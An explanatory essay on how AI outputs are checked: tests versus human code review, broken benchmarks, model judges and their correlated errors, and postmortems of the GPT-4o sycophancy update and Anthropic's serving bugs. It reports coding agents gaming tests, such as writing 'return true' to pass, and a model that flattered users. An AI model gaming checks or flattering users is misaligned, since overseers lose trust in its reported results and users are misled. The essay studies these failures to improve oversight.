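| Repair £300, excess £2,800 | No | Passed |
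| Payment due £2,500 | Yes | Flagged |

The rule misses the swapped amounts because both are in the file. It wrongly flags the payment due because the model calculated that figure by subtraction. A second rule that does the subtraction would prevent the false alarm, and a third that matches each amount to its label would catch the swap. Each rule takes little compute and runs on every summary, so it is worth having many. But no rule of this kind will detect that a summary makes an honest claimant sound evasive.

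### What a test leaves out

Software is easier to check than prose because a computer can run it. A test gives a program an input and compares the result with the expected one. The insurer's payment program should subtract the excess from the claim and pay nothing if the result is below zero. One test might enter a claim of £1,000 with an excess of £200 and check that the program pays £800.

A program that lacked the rule against payments below zero would pass this test, but calculate a payment of −£100 for a claim of £100. A program that returned £800 for every claim would also pass. More tests would expose both faults, but no practical number of tests covers every combination of claim, excess, policy type and date.

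A proof can cover every possible input. In early 2026 an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, in Lean. According to De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a talk at the University of Minnesota, the AI first got the code through the existing tests and then proved it correct for every possible input. Someone then attacked the result with a flood of strange inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and described the outcome in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. According to an extract on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the compression code itself, but two bugs turned up outside what the proofs covered. One of them was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

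Few programs come with proofs of correctness, so tests remain the usual automatic check on AI-written code. How much the tests miss depends on who reviews the code and what that reviewer expects of it.

### What maintainers rejected

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published the most direct comparison of automated tests with human review. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent is given a problem description and changes the project's code, then an automatic grader runs tests to decide whether the change works. Normally, the project's maintainers, who look after its code, decide which changes to merge.

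METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems. The changes came from five models, the oldest released in mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. Most of them had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers decided whether to merge each change or ask for revisions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

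The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their own earlier standards, about as often as the Sandia inspectors rejected good parts. METR therefore scaled its results so that a 68% acceptance rate counts as 100%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

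On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's. Without the scaling, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Only 0.2% of the summaries that passed the insurer's invented check were faulty.

Whether these are serious misses depends on the reasons. The maintainers had three to choose from:

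- poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions;
- damage to other parts of the program;
- failure to fix the problem at all.

Some changes passed the tests without fixing the problem, which matters to everyone. Poor code quality matters to the people who will maintain the code for years, though a user might never notice it. The mix of these two faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed without fixing the problem. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality.

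METR lists several reasons for caution. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise, so the study doesn't show that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. Some conditions favoured the AI, since the reviewers were told to overlook missing tests and knew that the changes had passed a grader.

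The scaled gap also varied widely between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and 43 for pytest, a testing tool. A company that wants to know how much its own tests miss would learn more from having its engineers review 50 changes that passed than from the average.

The models in the study are now more than a year old, and their successors are much better programmers. It is less clear whether the gap between tests and reviewers has closed. METR found weak signs that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the grader's, but the trend disappeared when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time. The code changes in the study were also small. The human-written versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier comparison of 18 tasks, where METR (2025) also concluded that automatic scoring overestimates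 what agents can do.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that real projects had merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied. This figure isn't comparable with METR's, because the changes were refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and because in real projects the author of a change can respond to comments. It does suggest that agents' work is often acceptable when someone can ask for revisions.

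Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database query engine Apache DataFusion, is less positive. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, written in December, reports that a lot of AI-generated code is still "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom rather than the cause. Tests can't detect whether a change is needed. The project's backlog of proposed changes grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours. Many of these proposals probably came from people who put little effort into them, so they may not represent what a careful user gets from the same models.

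Other reviewers also seem to want more than a passing test. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Roy (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Their willingness to review AI-written code depended on whether it had a limited scope, a stated reason, validation beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer for it. They did not reject code merely because an AI had written it.

### Tests that reject correct work

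Tests also raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the benchmark that METR used. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it.

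Many of the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so a working solution could still fail. A test for the insurer's payment program might require the result as "£800.00" when the instructions said only to calculate the payment. This tends to happen because the original programmer wrote the tests for one particular solution, and the benchmark then used them to check other solutions.

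Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete work through. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. People can investigate the failures that an overly strict test produces, but they have no obvious reason to look into a pass from an overly lenient one. For the same reason, misses are harder to count than false alarms in any automatic check.

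The best pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken and 70% were sound, the best model must have passed at least a tenth of all tasks despite a fault in the test or the instructions. Some of those solutions may have been good, but the score doesn't show which ones.

### Passing the check without doing the job

Developers often train an AI system to pass a check, or tell it to keep trying until it does. The system may then find a way to pass that has little to do with what the check was for. A loom's thread sensor stays reliable because the thread doesn't adapt to it.

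This can happen without anything that resembles cheating. Suppose a check catches 90% of faulty summaries, and the software asks the model for a new summary whenever one fails. For one difficult file, the model always gets something wrong. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of slipping through, the probability that a faulty summary passes within *k* attempts is

1 − 0.9^*k*.

Suppose a check catches 90% of bad outputs and a model keeps retrying a file it always gets wrong. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a bad version passes is 10% with one attempt, 41% with five and 65% with ten. After ten attempts, the check's effective catch rate on that file has dropped from 90% to 35%. Sending the file to a person after two failures would keep the chance of a miss at 19%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that receives the error message can tailor its next attempt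 to what the check measures.

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can access what, met a cruder version. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the company's coding agents began to take shortcuts once they had tests to pass. One was to write "return true", which makes a piece of code report success whatever the input. If a function decides whether a user may open a document, and the tests cover only users who should have access, "return true" passes every test and also lets in everybody else.

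Agents that write their own tests create a related problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts to make software faster. In 17 of 28 fixes that projects had merged, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code. Such a test can confirm that the new code gives the same answers, but it provides no evidence of a speed-up. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement by their criterion, and 9 showed no significant gain or made things worse.

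The study doesn't establish that the agents were gaming anything, since people also write uninformative tests and speed is hard to test. It does offer an easy way to check a new test, which is to run it on the old code, where it should fail. Software can do this for every fix and send any test that passes on both versions to a person for review.

It also helps to prevent the agent from editing the specification. The Riemann proof was convincing partly because Alpöge's code had to prove a statement that was already in Mathlib. An agent that can edit both the program and its tests has no such constraint. The insurer's engineers could let the coding agent run the payment program's tests but not change them, and hide some tests from it entirely.

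### StrongDM's ban on code review

StrongDM took that idea much further. A team of three, formed in July 2025, forbids people to write or review code. The team writes specifications and works on descriptions of what the software should do for its users. According to McCarthy, they decided ordinary tests were not enough because an agent could rewrite a test to suit the code or write code that passed trivially.

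The team replaced tests with scenarios, each of which describes a user's attempt to complete a task from beginning to end. It often stores these outside the code, where the coding agents can't see them. A language model judges the results, and the team then calculates what it calls satisfaction, the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

StrongDM's product has to work with other companies' services, and testing against the real ones would be slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. StrongDM had agents build working copies of six of these services, including Slack, Google Docs and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies, including failures that nobody would want to cause on the live services.

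*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) is a sympathetic account by a programmer who visited the team in October 2025. It compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well. The agents built each copy from the service's public documentation, and the team used popular programs written for the real service to test whether the copy behaved the same way. This is a sensible precaution, but a copy can still differ from the original where the documentation is wrong about behaviour that none of those programs relies on.

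The strongest argument for the approach is that it checks far more than a reviewer can. A tired reviewer reads a change once, and the experiments on inspectors give little reason to expect that reading to catch most of the faults. Running thousands of scenarios an hour tests combinations that a reviewer would never think through. Compulsory review also limits the whole team to the reviewer's pace when an agent can write code faster than anyone can read it.

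*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a critique from Stanford Law School, objects that the models writing the code and the models judging it may have the same blind spots. It also argues that nobody would be clearly responsible if the software failed, because liability law, contracts and audits all assume that someone looked at the work. A customer who asks how StrongDM built a product could get a truthful answer about satisfaction scores and have no standard for judging whether they were good enough. Engineers who go several years without reading code may also lose the ability to diagnose failures. The critique accepts that the agents' code might be better than human code.

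The satisfaction score also counts every failure equally. If 990 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the score is 99% whether the ten failures are all untidy messages or include one former employee who could still open confidential files. For a product that controls access, that one failure matters more than the other nine, so someone has to read the failures as well as the score.

StrongDM's division of labour resembles the one that worked for the Riemann hypothesis, because people read the specification and machines check the rest. But StrongDM's checking is much weaker. Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof against exact rules, while the scenarios cover only the situations that someone or something wrote down, and a model judges whether each run passed. The two approaches become more alike the more of the important behaviour the team can turn into exact rules, such as "no former employee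 can open any file".

There is little published evidence from the factory's first months. Willison saw working demonstrations after three months, and StrongDM has released one substantial program, a system for storing AI conversations with about 32,000 lines of code that anyone can inspect. McCarthy's account gives no defect rates, record of security failures or comparison with reviewed code. It suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. Ten months later, Lamb did not know of any valuable production system that agents had built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review, though this is one experienced engineer's knowledge and not a survey. A company considering the approach could get better evidence itself by reviewing a random half of its agents' changes for a few months, releasing the rest on automatic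 checks alone, and comparing how many faults customers report in each half.

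## Checking outputs with another model

The model that scores StrongDM's scenarios is a model judge, a language model that grades or flags a model's outputs. Developers use judges for work with no exact specification, such as summaries, advice and research proposals. A judge can check each of the insurer's summaries against its claim file. It can also check for problems that no format rule covers, such as wording that makes an honest claimant sound evasive. A judge always gives an answer, even when it is wrong, and it is difficult to know how often its answers are right.

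### Setting up a judge

Most judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good output. The insurer's criteria might be that each injury belongs to the right person, that the summary leaves out nothing that would change the payment, and that the wording is neutral. Narrow criteria like these are more useful than "Is this a good summary?" because when the judge and a claims handler disagree, the insurer can see which one they disagree about.

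Some judges also get a reference answer, a correct answer that somebody prepared beforehand. The judge then only has to decide whether the output means the same thing as the reference. The insurer could write reference summaries for a few hundred test files, but new claims arrive without them, so in daily use the judge has to redo much of the summarising model's work.

A model that checks another model's outputs can miss many errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had models answer hard exam questions in their own words and asked other models to mark the answers without reference answers. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct. The smaller model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Unless the smaller model did better without options to choose from,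 the judge must have passed at least half of its wrong answers. Today's judges are far stronger, but they also mark answers from far stronger models.

The checking model can score one output or choose between two. A pairwise choice suits an insurer deciding which of two models writes better summaries. But the better summary may still be unfit to use, so holding back bad ones requires a score or a pass-or-flag decision for each summary.

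When a model compares two outputs, its choice also depends on which comes first. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two research proposals was better, then swapped their order. The swap changed the probability a model gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders cancels the direct effect, but the models most sensitive to order were still less accurate on average. Pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped are good candidates for human inspection.

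### Detecting invented facts

Language models sometimes produce claims that have no basis in the source. One kind of detector splits an output into separate claims, finds the source passage relevant to each, and uses a model to classify the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. At the insurer, such a detector would flag a summary that mentions a police report if the file contains none.

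A detector that only checks the claims in a summary can't find omissions, because an omitted fact isn't among those claims. To find omissions, the insurer would have to list the important facts in the file and look for each one in the summary, and someone would still have to decide which facts are important.

The other kind of detector needs no source. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method based on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The software collects, say, ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "the bumper was cracked" and "there was a crack in the bumper" count as one answer. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

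semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over all the groups. It is 0 when every answer means the same thing and rises as they scatter. The idea is that a model that is making something up will often make up something different next time.

Suppose the insurer asks its model three questions about one file, ten times each.

| Question | Answers | Semantic entropy | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
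| Who was driving? | Ms Okafor (10) | 0 | Ms Okafor |
| When was the car repaired? | 3 March (5), 13 March (3), 30 March (2) | 1.49 | The file gives no date |
| Which passenger hurt their neck? | Mr Lee (10) | 0 | Mr Shah |

The method correctly flags the repair date, but it accepts the injured passenger's name because all ten answers give the same wrong one. The medical report refers only to "the front passenger", and the claim form lists Mr Lee first although he sat in the back. The model's answer is Mr Lee every time, so asking it again doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues said clearly that they aimed to detect arbitrary errors and that consistent ones were a separate problem.

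A second model could catch this fault by comparing the summary with the file, which contains the seating plan. But that model might also assume that the first name on the form is the front passenger. The main question about using one model to check another is whether the second would make the same mistake as the first.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of faults. The share that gets past both is

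(share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses).

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of faults get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. The second check can have the same overall miss rate in both cases, as these figures for 1,000 faults show.

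| Overlap between the misses | First check misses | Second check misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Second misses half of the first's misses | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Same misses | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A less accurate second check can therefore catch more of the faults that the first check misses. A second check that misses 30% of faults, independently of the first, would leave 30 of the 1,000 undetected, compared with 50 for the more accurate check in the middle row.

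Two checks can miss many of the same faults even when they have nothing in common, because some faults are harder for both to detect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 faults are easy and 100 are hard, and each check misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. Each then misses 18 easy faults and 82 hard ones, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 67 of the hard faults and less than one of the easy ones get past both checks, which is nearly 7% of all faults.

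The same arithmetic applies when the second check is a person. In *Bias in the Loop*, people checking greenhouse gas figures missed most of the errors that involved a violation of the written definitions. If a model judge also tends to miss these errors, a human reader who checks after it will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than the reader's average catch rate suggests.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

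Several studies have measured how similar models' mistakes are, but they measure different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard where 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

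Random picking is a weak baseline because exam writers include wrong options that look right, and two people who both get a question wrong will often choose the same one. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions and would appear among human candidates too.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't account for how often that happens, so it also shouldn't be read as the chance that a second model misses what the first missed. Here are two invented pairs of models, in which each model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong.

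| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair A | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Pair B | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The agreement rate is the same, but pair B has five times as many shared errors. For a check that only passes or flags outputs, the "both wrong" column is the one that matters, because the check can miss a fault only by passing it.

The "same wrong answer" column matters when a judge works out its own answer and compares, because it then passes a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. The judge would pass 6 of the other model's 100 wrong answers in pair A and 30 in pair B. It would also reject the other model's correct answers when only the judge was wrong, which happens 90 times in pair A and 50 in pair B.

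Both effects appeared when Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it shared some of their mistakes, and underrated more accurate ones, because it failed to identify right answers to questions it had got wrong. The overrating was often largest for models from the judge's own provider. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model against known answers, so a judge's record with last year's summarising model may not carry over to this year's.

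They also tested a task closer to the insurer's, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings had a correlation of around 0.65 (0 would mean unrelated and 1 identical). That figure probably overstates how similar the models' errors are. If the person who rated a résumé was unusually harsh, every model's rating of it looks too high, so the deviations match even if the models' ratings are accurate.

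### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues built a measure that does count how often both models are wrong. It is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and it compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent but equally accurate. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* the expected agreement, then

CAPA = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

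When two checks each miss 10% of faults and the second misses half of those the first missed, both are right on 85% of faults and both are wrong on 5%, so *o* is 0.90. Independent checks would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so *e* is 0.82. CAPA is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. It would be 0 for independent checks and 1 for identical ones. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

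Earlier research had found that judges tend to favour their own outputs. The usual remedy is to pick a judge that isn't one of the models under test, and Goel and colleagues tested whether that was enough. They compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 questions. Judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

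Much of that correlation doesn't reflect bias, since accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The Qwen judge gave 71% to a smaller model from its own family and only 67% to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. An insurer that used this judge to choose between the two would have picked the less accurate model. Excluding a judge's own outputs from a comparison therefore removes only the most obvious part of the bias.

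The study can't establish that similarity causes the higher scores. To test that, someone would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do this cleanly.

Models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band, and found that mistakes were more alike in the higher bands. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on both leaderboards and in the résumé task. All of these models are at least a year and a half old, and today's best are far more accurate, so we can't safely assume that the trend has continued at the same rate.

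Fewer faults can get through in total even as models grow more similar. If better models each miss 4% of faults and the second misses 70% of what the first missed, 2.8% get past both, compared with 5% in the earlier example. But the second model catches only 30% of the faults the first one missed, so a team that planned on 90% will let through more faults than it expected.

### Mixing model families

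Using judges from different companies helps a little. On the larger leaderboard, even unrelated models agreed on wrong answers about 40% of the time. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points for otherwise similar models, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8.

Models from different companies may not be different models, either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

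*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors directly, on pairs of answers where people had already marked one as better. Across different models it averaged 0.24. For two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, it was 0.36 to 0.39. If *m* is the miss rate of each judge and *r* the correlation, the share of faults that both miss is

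*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If two judges each miss 10% of faults, a correlation of 0.24 between their misses means that 3.2% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, 4.2% to 4.5% get past both, and if their misses were independent, 1% would. These figures are rough because the correlation might be different for faults in summaries. They suggest that changing the model is worth doing but still leaves about three times as many shared misses as independence would.

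Adding more judges runs into the same limit. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated judges are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6 independent ones. A thousand would be worth just under five, because the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1/*r*. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that its own panel of ten is worth 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Treating 1,000 votes from ten judges on 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations therefore makes the result seem much more certain than it is.

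*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even lower figure for nine judges from seven model families, and almost no benefit from using more than five. It tested the judges on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human verdicts on each item. An invented-fact detector does a very similar task when it checks whether a file supports a claim. More complex ways of weighting the votes didn't help, because the votes themselves lacked the necessary information.

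The insurer would probably gain more from combining a judge with a different kind of check. A rule that compares amounts with the file can't detect misattributed injuries, but it can catch a wrong amount that a judge accepts because the sentence is fluent. To measure the benefit, the insurer can run both on the planted faults it already uses to test reviewers and count how many of the judge's misses the rule catches. If the judge misses 10%, 200 planted faults will provide only about 20 misses, so the estimate will be rough at first.

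### Research proposals

TASTE is a hard case for judges because the quality of a research proposal is a matter of opinion until someone does the research. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

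Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. Discussion alone did not raise the agreement rate, but it reached 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing them.

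The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that researcher scored higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, and the other 18 models ranged from about 41% upwards. All 19 results are within the range that guessing could produce.

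Even the 60% is uncertain, because with 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points either way. If 19 models' preferences were unrelated to the experts' or to each other's, the best model would still reach 60% in roughly four tests out of ten. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings.

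Like the researchers, the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that this had driven their choice 42% of the time. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it matched the experts on only about 4 of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. A team that reads its judge's explanations can find this kind of problem and fix it with little effort.

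A reader commenting on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Fable 5 wrote relatively little reasoning and, as the reader understood it, could not search the web. The objection is reasonable if the test is meant to show the best judgment either side is capable of. It matters less for an organisation that wants to replace quick human reviews with quick automatic ones.

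Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count them among the leading models on general tests of agents' work. With so few pairs, the low scores may be partly bad luck, but such strong models would probably do better if the task required only general ability.

The labels record what experienced researchers preferred, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which were right. A judge that was better than the researchers at assessing proposals would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. That is possible, but the results contain no evidence of it, and disagreeing with the experts is hardly a reason for a company to rely on a judge.

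### Where judges keep up with people

Judges do much better on some tasks that also lack an exact specification. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4's choices between two chatbot answers matched human experts' choices 85% of the time, while the experts matched each other 81% of the time. A judge can score higher than a typical expert on this measure without making better choices, because individual experts have quirks and a judge whose preferences are close to the average will agree with most of them.

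Medicine is a more demanding example. For HealthBench, published by OpenAI in 2025, doctors wrote the criteria for grading a model's replies to health questions. Many of the criteria are narrow, such as whether the reply tells someone with a certain symptom to seek emergency care. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with doctors' verdicts on criteria that several doctors had agreed were important. In five of the seven subject areas, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched the doctors' better than the average doctor's verdicts matched those of other doctors.

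The two tasks differ from TASTE in how much people had decided beforehand. Doctors had already decided that the advice to seek emergency care mattered, so the judge only had to check whether the reply contained it. In TASTE, the judge also had to decide what mattered, on a subject where experts barely agreed at first.

Another way to avoid relying on experts' opinions is to score a judge against something anyone can count. *TastyBench*, a test of whether models can predict which research will prove valuable, ranks papers by how fast they gather citations. It treats this as a decent measure of how much a paper helped its field. But citations also depend on factors such as who wrote the paper and what else came out that month, so a judge could assess the idea well and still get the ranking wrong.

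Before trusting a judge with any of its rubric, the insurer can sort the questions by how well people agree on them. Two experienced handlers answer every question for the same 100 summaries, without conferring, and the judge does the same. Suppose the handlers agree on 97 summaries about whether each injury is attributed to the right person, and the judge agrees with them on 95 of those. The judge is then a serious candidate for that question, provided the 100 summaries include enough misattributed injuries to test it. If the handlers agree on only 60 summaries about whether an omission matters, the insurer can't yet tell how well the judge answers that question. The handlers first need to discuss the other 40 and write down their decisions.

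## Finding faults that no check was written for

A rubric covers only the questions someone thought to include. The insurer's judge checks for injuries attributed to the wrong passenger because the insurer has already seen that fault. How organisations discover faults they haven't seen before is harder to study, because few publish what went wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three episodes in which a faulty product passed their checks and reached the public.

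### A model that agreed too much

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too quick to agree with users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

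Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, along with safety tests. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Expert testers also talked to the model. Some thought it felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy, which nobody had specifically asked them to look for. OpenAI decided to launch the update.

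The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings among other things, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning them. A model that won approval through flattery would do well in both the training and the test.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards OpenAI began adding evaluations for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the measurements look good, and planned an early trial phase for users who want to give feedback.

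OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's written guidelines for how its models should behave explicitly discouraged it. But nobody had built a check for it that could stop a launch.

### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the complaints were at first hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, and the company started investigating only in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. It found three bugs in the software that runs the models:

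- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and code contained obvious errors.
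- A change on 25 or 26 August exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. It sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

Anthropic usually relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also did spot checks and released changes to a small group first. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a programming agent that writes a stray character may see the resulting error message and remove the character, so the finished program still passes.

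Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's server change. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped identify and isolate the bugs.

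Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better separate working software from broken software. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. An evaluation on a correctly configured test server can't detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong server.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic seemed to have no small automatic test for the compiler bug and was just going to rely more on evaluations. The objection has some force, since "the most probable token must never disappear" is an exact rule that a program can check. But whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so a test would have caught it only under the right conditions,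 much like ByteDance's tests for faulty chips. Anthropic eventually fixed the bug by dropping the approximate calculation that contained it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen. Its tests had shown that medium gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so the company raised it on 7 April.

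On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug went undetected through several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

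The engineers then reran the automatic code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 but missed it when it used the older Opus 4.6. A better model may catch faults that a check misses today, so it is worth rerunning old failures whenever the model behind a check improves. But the result covers only one bug, and the engineers already knew which change contained it. It doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on thousands of harmless changes.

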